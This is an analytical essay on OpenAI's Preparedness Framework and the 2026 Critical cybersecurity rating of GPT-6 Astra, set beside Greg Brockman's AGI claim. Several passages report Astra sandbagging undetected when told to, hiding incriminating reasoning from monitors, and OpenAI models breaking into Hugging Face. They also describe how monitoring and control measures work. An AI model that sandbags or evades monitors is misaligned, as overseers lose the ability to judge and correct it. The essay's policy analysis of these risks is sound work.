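OpenAI plans for two ways a model could cause severe harm. The first is that a malicious user exploits it, and the protections against this include refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access. The second is that the model does harm on its own. To address this risk, OpenAI has to show, for example, that the model reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch harmful behavior, or that the model has no access to the systems it would need to cause the harm.

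The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no number for how safe a model must be. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI says almost nothing about how confident it has to be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He thought the new version was better structured and dealt much better with misaligned models inside the company, but worried that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misaligned models.

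The objection about confidence is strong because OpenAI's leaders also make the decisions. They appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other company. These conditions are meant to limit how far OpenAI's standards can fall if companies end up in the kind of race that the charter's promise to stop competing was meant to prevent.

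### Reaching Critical before the rules were ready

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in cybersecurity before the update. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule this out, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it on September 1, when version 2 of the framework still applied.

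OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had slowed down in the meantime, with a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release and a longer hold on the largest planned training run. Smaller-scale training continued. Whether the framework required a complete halt depends on when the rule began to apply. In August OpenAI had not confirmed Critical abilities but could not rule them out, and by the time it confirmed them, it already considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. A published standard for Critical safeguards would have let outsiders check that judgement.

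The planned rewrite of the framework fits the explanation that OpenAI sets its rules in response to threats and incidents. OpenAI attributed its added urgency to the break-in at Hugging Face, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. It told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, but it also didn't attribute them to a new idea of AGI.

### Autonomy moves down the list

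Version 2 also introduced Research Categories, which are abilities that might lead to severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for them, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. There are five:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
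- Sandbagging is deliberately doing worse on a test than in real use.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation means surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving people or sabotaging the code that is supposed to control the model.
- The nuclear and radiological category covers help with creating such weapons. OpenAI can't study nuclear weapons fully because much of the necessary information is classified.

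The first version of the framework tracked "Model Autonomy" as one category. Version 2 splits it into three and tracks only one of them, self-improvement, because OpenAI thought the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication were not mature enough. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous" systems throughout this period. If that definition had guided the choice of tests, OpenAI would have had good reason to keep tracking autonomy closely.

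Autonomy still matters under version 2 because the entry for long-range autonomy requires OpenAI to report on its safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category. This partly answers Stein-Perlman's worry that cybersecurity is the only trigger, though a report is a weaker requirement than a specific safeguard.

### Five criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which the company based partly on Meta's safety framework:

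- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the ability can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale in OpenAI's definition.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, on the same scale, with the same people or at the same cost, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
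- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

The risk that a model helps an expert design a new contagious virus meets all five criteria. The expert could release the virus and kill millions of people. Evaluators can test the model on parts of the design work. The expert might never have succeeded without AI, and nobody can recall a virus once it has spread.

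In the framework, OpenAI mentions neither mass job loss nor the concentration of power. It doesn't explain why it left them out, so the best way to look for reasons is to apply its own criteria.

| Criterion | Mass job loss | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Met | Met |
| Measurable | Arguable | Probably not met |
| Severe | Arguable | Met |
| Net new | Probably met | Probably met |
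| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably not met | Probably met |

### Job loss

If AI put five million people earning $60,000 a year out of work, they would lose $300 billion in the first year, which is severe harm if lost wages count as economic damage. But if their employers got the same work done for $50 billion, owners and customers would be $250 billion better off, and the economy as a whole would have lost nothing. OpenAI doesn't specify whether damage means the victims' losses or the net loss to society. Counting only net losses would oddly imply that stealing $300 billion does no damage, since the thief gains what the victims lose.

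OpenAI asks only for tests that track the potential for harm. It uses a virology test, for example, even though the test can't predict whether anyone will build a weapon. The risk of job loss is difficult to measure because a high test score doesn't mean that anyone will lose a job. But GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test models on the work that people might lose, so they are at least as close to measuring job loss as the virology test is to measuring weapon-building.

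Machines have replaced workers for centuries, so job loss in general is not new, but the criterion includes scale and cost. No software available in 2021 could have cheaply replaced bookkeepers, illustrators and programmers at the same time.

The clearest reason for leaving out job loss is that it is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. A virus can cross a border before a government has met to discuss it, but layoffs usually take months or years, which gives a government time to pay benefits, fund training or tax the companies that gain.

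Even this is arguable. A 58-year-old bookkeeper who retrains as a payroll manager may find that AI can do that job too. If AI keeps improving faster than people can retrain, benefits can replace their income but not their careers. A remedy also has to be feasible, because a generous benefit doesn't help anyone if no parliament will pass it.

### Concentration of power

Today, a president who lost an election and ordered officials to falsify the result would need clerks, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and many of them might refuse. If AI systems did most of their jobs, the president would need far fewer people to agree.

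A government that seized power this way could kill thousands of people, so the harm could be severe. Coups have a long history, but one carried out by a dozen people without an army would be new. It could also be hard to undo, because the new rulers would control the courts and elections that might otherwise remove them.

No test of the model alone can closely track this risk. Evaluators could test whether a model would help to falsify an electoral roll, whether someone had secretly trained it to favour its developer, and whether it can run a government office. But the same model would get the same scores in a country with independent courts and in one without them, although the danger would be very different.

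OpenAI was more lenient with self-improvement, which it tracks because a rapid acceleration of AI research is "potentially irremediable" and could cause severe harms that are hard to predict. The same could be said of a group using AI to take over a country, but OpenAI can at least measure how fast its own research moves and has no comparable way to measure a takeover.

A risk that is hard to measure could still become a Research Category, because those categories are partly for abilities that need better threat models and tests. One ability relevant to job loss and concentrated power is Level 5 of OpenAI's 2024 scale, AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Such an AI could put the staff out of work and remove their chance to refuse an order. The framework could cover this ability even if OpenAI objects that job loss and concentrated power are outcomes rather than abilities.

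### The case for leaving it to governments

The strongest defence of the omission is that a lab's safeguards are poorly suited to these problems. A filter can block requests for instructions on growing a pathogen, because few people have a good reason to ask. Blocking requests to balance a company's accounts wouldn't be useful, because each customer has a legitimate purpose and the harm comes from millions of them doing the same thing. Even if OpenAI withheld the model, employers could buy a similar one from another company.

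A Critical threshold for job loss would also let OpenAI's leaders decide how much unemployment a country should accept. Cheaper accounting, for example, hurts bookkeepers but helps the small businesses that pay them. An elected government can weigh those interests and compensate the people who lose, while OpenAI has no mandate to do so and no power to tax.

But governments need advance warning, and labs see their strongest models first. OpenAI could measure the danger and publish its findings without promising to halt anything. It already does some of this through GDPval, outside the framework, but the framework doesn't require it to continue.

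The defence is much weaker for concentrated power, because the government may be the one seizing it. The danger could also come from the company, and its own framework would then be a poor safeguard because the leaders who make the final decisions might be the people it needs to restrain. Independent courts, competition authorities and outside auditors seem better suited to this risk than a Tracked Category or the government in office.

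Like OpenAI's framework, those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no threshold for mass job loss, although these two companies describe advanced AI differently. A shared focus on sudden catastrophes, or a shared commercial interest in selling AI to employers, therefore explains the omission better than OpenAI's definition of AGI does. The charter could still have influenced OpenAI's omissions, because the company wants to build systems that outperform people at most paid work, and a threshold for replacing workers would treat progress towards that goal as a danger.

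### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI tracked it in 2023 and stopped in 2025, which shows how the criteria work in practice.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the first version's threshold for the Critical level, which a model would have reached if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. To reach the High level, a model would have needed to be roughly as persuasive as someone who can change a whole country's opinions.

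OpenAI said it dropped the persuasion category because persuasion risks don't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and because many of them need solutions from society as a whole. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what OpenAI would do instead. Its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, would cover manipulation. OpenAI would also restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and continue to investigate people who used them for influence operations. It was also supporting state laws and technical standards for showing where AI-generated content comes from.

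Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with ordinary persuasion, but he argued that OpenAI should still track the extreme kind. He said that no social response could cope with a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything, and that a preparedness framework is meant to look for dangers long before they become problems. He also asked OpenAI's own o3 model, whose answer called the company's reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, since it can depend on how someone phrases the question.

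Mowshowitz is right about the extreme case. A model at the old Critical level could persuade an engineer to disable a power station's safety system, or a general to order an attack. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and nobody could have done it at will with 2021 tools. OpenAI's reasons apply much better to a model that writes slightly more effective campaign leaflets. OpenAI could have dropped the lower levels and kept the highest one.

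### What the EU and California require

In May 2026, OpenAI covered manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices meet new legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A company can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show how it meets them. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI says the code requires it to publish a summary of its safety framework, document its risk assessment for each covered model, and consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

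California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on new frontier models and report critical safety incidents. The catastrophic risks it lists include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. Manipulation isn't on the list, so the manipulation category in OpenAI's new document almost certainly comes from the EU code.

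Neither law depends on a definition of AGI. The new framework applies to models that meet legal thresholds for computing power, while OpenAI can apply the Preparedness Framework to any model that might reach one of its capability thresholds.

The new framework also sets a much lower threshold for harm. It uses roughly the same figures as SB 53, 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and the harm must come from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would meet this threshold but fall far below the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework. Mass unemployment still wouldn't qualify, because separate decisions by thousands of employers are not a single incident.

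The new document has three tiers each for weapons and cyberattacks, and Tiers 2 and 3 repeat OpenAI's existing High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Its tiers for loss of control go further than the Preparedness Framework, where most of the relevant abilities are only Research Categories. At Tier 3 for loss of control, a model is better than the most expert humans at "most complex projects", works alone for long periods and can hide what it is doing from monitors.

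Apart from the hiding, this is close to the charter's definition of AGI without the economic value. The resemblance is the best evidence in either framework that OpenAI's idea of AGI might have influenced a threshold. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Anyone worried about losing control of an AI system would also have reason to ask how capable, independent and secretive it was, however they defined AGI.

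### A new category without a new threshold

The Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for three of its four risks, but not for harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines this risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before release. OpenAI was already investigating influence operations when it dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the Frontier Governance Framework commits it to little that is new.

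OpenAI has a reasonable argument for monitoring. Suppose ten million people vote in an election and the winner is ahead by 40,000. A campaign that used AI to switch just over 20,000 votes to the runner-up, or about one vote in 500, would reverse the result. In a trial with 1,000 people, an effect of that size would change about two votes, which researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. Investigators who found thousands of fake accounts spreading the same story would have much better evidence.

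The argument doesn't work for the extreme persuasion that OpenAI used to track. If a model could convince 900 out of 1,000 people to act against their own interests, a small trial would reveal it. Researchers could test the model on harmless choices, such as whether to give up part of a payment, and compare it with skilled human persuaders. Monitoring would detect this ability only after the public had access to the model.

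The EU code therefore changed which risks OpenAI lists but didn't lead it to set a new capability threshold. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rated the model in the three Tracked Categories, which don't include manipulation. It did use long conversations with simulated users to test whether Astra encourages emotional reliance, and reported the share of replies that complied with its policies. Those results describe how the model normally treats people, but a safety team worried about manipulation would also need to know how much the model could influence them if told to try.

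## GPT-6 Astra: an AGI claim beside a safety rating

In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI rated its new model GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It based the rating on a written threshold and several weeks of tests. The same week, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived, but he gave no definition or test for his claim.

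### From a break-in to a launch

Astra was not involved when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. But on the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. A White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

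On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. Fortune (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped any AI development over safety concerns, and noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level. But OpenAI later said it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to secure its training systems. It gave no exact dates, so the pause may have begun before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical.

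OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer while it set stricter conditions for such runs. It estimated that the new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The large run restarted on August 28. Four days later OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and on September 3 it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow over the next few days.

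### What Brockman claimed

At the press briefing where he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

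He was no more precise in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He recalled that OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. That claim is hard to disprove, because it covers three models and each listener can choose the threshold.

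Some coverage presented Brockman's opinion as a company announcement. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI itself considered Astra the likely start of AGI, and linked the claim to the charter's definition. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported it as Brockman's personal belief and added that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's official account did not use the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI has previously said that its board decides when it has attained AGI, so a remark by its president doesn't settle whether it has.

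The Next Web wrote that Brockman was using the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI, which it gave as systems generally smarter than humans. That phrase comes from a separate OpenAI essay, while the charter's definition concerns paid work. Brockman doesn't seem to have relied on either definition.

He gave one reason for his view, Astra's ability to use a computer, as Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. He told Stratechery that until now an AI could use a program only if someone had built a special connection to it. A model that can work with a screen, keyboard and mouse could use almost any software an office worker uses. This brings his claim closer to the charter, since so much paid work happens on computers. But a model with all of a worker's tools can still do the job badly.

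Brockman's enthusiasm contrasts with a remark attributed to Sam Altman. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a post on an apparently automated blog, quotes Altman as telling a podcast a few days earlier that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term". Information Age also reported that he had dismissed the term as marketing. The quotation may not be exact, but the opinion fits a similar, better-documented comment he made on CNBC in the summer of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The two men may not disagree much. Siegler thought Brockman was also treating AGI as a marketing term, and using it to OpenAI's advantage.

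Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the firmest claim, writing three days after the launch that AGI had arrived. The Next Web noted that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and made the chips used to train Astra, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. These interests don't make him wrong, but he didn't define AGI.

### Three separate ratings

OpenAI's safety rating had to be more specific than the AGI claim. OpenAI rated Astra in each of the three Tracked Categories in its Preparedness Framework and published the evidence in the system card.

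| Tracked Category | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system, and turned them into working attacks without guidance |
| Biological and chemical | High | Exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and on none of four tests for the Critical level |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Solved 78% of 41 real research bugs, which was still below the threshold |

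OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was inflated, because the model's training data might have included some of the software flaws in the test. In one task, Astra failed with the intended flaw, then succeeded with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. At the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

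OpenAI's most demanding tests used real software. In one, security experts gave Astra a goal, ordinary research tools, and the source code of a widely used browser. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had broken into a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release.

An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but never succeeded against a target with all its defences in place. OpenAI and Irregular tested different targets, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that Astra was closer to the borderline than a perfect score on ExploitBench implies.

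In biology, OpenAI gave the High rating partly as a precaution. Astra exceeded three thresholds, but it passed one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Astra answered 63.3% of that test's 60 questions correctly, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI also counted each refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%, equivalent to 38 correct answers plus 16 refusals or incomplete answers. This method can overstate what a model knows, which is safer in a test for danger than understating it.

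The self-improvement tests included 41 research bugs that had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved the equivalent of 32. OpenAI also tested whether Astra could speed up the training of small models and win data science competitions. The company cautioned that success with a small model does not demonstrate the ability to design and run the huge training runs behind OpenAI's best models.

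### The safeguards and a weakness in them

OpenAI added safeguards against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without permission. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. Astra's refusal rate on requests designed to trick a model into helping was 91.5%, up from 59% for Sol. Separate monitors check conversations and block dangerous answers. OpenAI offers help with more advanced security work only to vetted users.

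To prevent Astra from acting on its own, OpenAI encrypts the model's files, isolates it during training and monitors its reasoning and actions. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. The monitor for customers' tasks can automatically pause or end many of them, but OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss problems or react too late.

Monitoring is also becoming harder. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told it to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would succeed.

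This matters most for the self-improvement rating, because a model that hid its ability could stay below the threshold. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests that told Astra to evade monitoring, so it doesn't suggest that Astra held back when OpenAI was rating it. But a low score from Astra is weaker evidence of low ability than the same score from a model that couldn't hide its intentions.

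### The rating created duties, and the claim did not

Brockman's claim gave OpenAI no new obligations. Its published agreement with Microsoft no longer depended on AGI, and its charter's promise to stop competing applies only when a rival is close to building AGI. None of the Preparedness Framework's thresholds mentions AGI. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review was voluntary and did not amount to advance clearance, and that Europe had no check before release.

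OpenAI would still have needed safeguards for a Critical model if Brockman had said that Astra was nowhere near AGI. If OpenAI had rated Astra only High in cybersecurity, Brockman could still have made his actual claim about AGI, but the framework would have required less protection.

The Critical rating did create a problem for the release. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified Critical-level safeguards, yet OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating. OpenAI's explanation amounts to saying that it had adequate safeguards by the time Astra was officially Critical. In August it paused only the work that failed its new security rules, because it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it used the time to strengthen and test its protections. An internal report on these protections informed the recommendation of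 its Safety Advisory Group and the final decision by its leaders. OpenAI then announced the Critical rating and its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient in the same post.

The weak point is the 25 days between August 7 and September 1. As a precaution, OpenAI treats a model as High in biology before it has firm proof. If it had been equally cautious about the Critical level in cybersecurity, the duty to halt would have begun on August 7, without waiting for the formal rating, and smaller-scale training would have had to stop until OpenAI had specified its safeguards.

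OpenAI could reply that it announced stricter controls that same day and continued only the work that met them, so it had already specified what the rule required. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it without a published Critical standard. OpenAI had also cited Astra's good behaviour as one reason it was safe to release. Six days after the launch, it revised the system card to explain that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

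### A research intern below the High threshold

In the same month, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", even though it rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement. Both can be true because the High threshold requires help equal to a very good mid-career engineer's, which is more than most people expect from an intern.

The two statements may also concern different models. The rating applies to Astra, and OpenAI later reached the same conclusion about two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The intern was a company-wide goal that OpenAI could meet with any of its models, including unreleased ones. By then, OpenAI had an internal model more capable than Astra. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that this model had generated a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in fluid mathematics.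 OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify the result, which was still subject to independent scrutiny.

OpenAI publishes a system card when it releases a model, but AI accelerates research inside the company, where staff can use stronger models. Outsiders therefore can't tell from Astra's rating whether the internal model had crossed the High threshold.

The rating doesn't refute Brockman's claim either. The charter's definition covers most paid work, and research engineering is only one occupation. An AI could in principle be better than most accountants, lawyers and designers but worse than a good research engineer.

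### What the 99.9% measured

The most widely repeated evidence for Brockman's claim was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two setups:

| | Standard setup | OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|
| What Astra keeps as it plays | Notes that it chooses to write | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed |
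| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the best run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score with the reasoning setting at "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies because every model plays under the same conditions. OpenAI's setup better reflects what its customers get, since it includes features the company designed for its own models. OpenAI made this argument in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after being puzzled by Sol's low scores.

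Much of the coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as did OpenAI's own launch table, which explained Astra's setup only in a footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, after making the same mistake itself, that Sol's score came from the standard setup and Astra's did not. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score after one generation, so the mismatched comparison exaggerated an advance that was already large.

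ARC Prize also compared Astra with people. It had asked about 500 members of the public to play the games, and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as a baseline. In OpenAI's setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient learners.

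ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra met that standard of efficiency on these games, but ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

The AGI Society compared Astra with a much longer list of proposed tests and found that neither Brockman nor Huang had chosen one. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. It also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. A model that uses a computer well could still fail the list's tests of robots and self-driving cars. The list also includes ten varied tasks proposed by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count success on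 at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

### Did anyone test "most economically valuable work"?

The AGI Society's list includes a test that comes close to the charter's definition. The employment test, proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, requires a machine to be able to do the jobs that people do for pay. The launch evidence included no comparable test.

OpenAI reported many results on useful work. Besides its 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of office processes, Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete ordinary tasks on a computer. But OpenAI's tables compare Astra with other AI models, and the charter's definition requires a comparison with people. The OSWorld score also includes partial credit, so Astra could have earned it by finishing nearly three-quarters of the tasks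 or by getting most of the way through all of them, a difference that would matter to an employer.

The professional-work table includes one broad index, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Astra scored 61.2 on it, behind three of Anthropic's Claude models, the highest of which, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65.7. These scores weaken the claim that Astra marked a new era. Anyone who called Astra AGI because of its general ability would have trouble denying the label to those three models.

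A direct test of the charter's definition would need a representative sample of paid work, weights for how much each kind is worth, and skilled workers doing the same tasks. GDPval covers part of this for office jobs, but the launch tables had no separate GDPval score. Astra's later score of about a fifth on the Remote Labor Index doesn't show whether it meets the definition either, since freelance design and animation make up a small share of all paid work.

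The charter also requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", and the strongest evidence of Astra's autonomy came from OpenAI's safety tests. Astra attacked the browser for 29 hours without a person suggesting what to try, directing up to 64 AI assistants of its own. On OSWorld, it worked for about 40 minutes per task. Companies pay security researchers to find browser flaws, so the browser test measured valuable work as well as danger, though only in one occupation.
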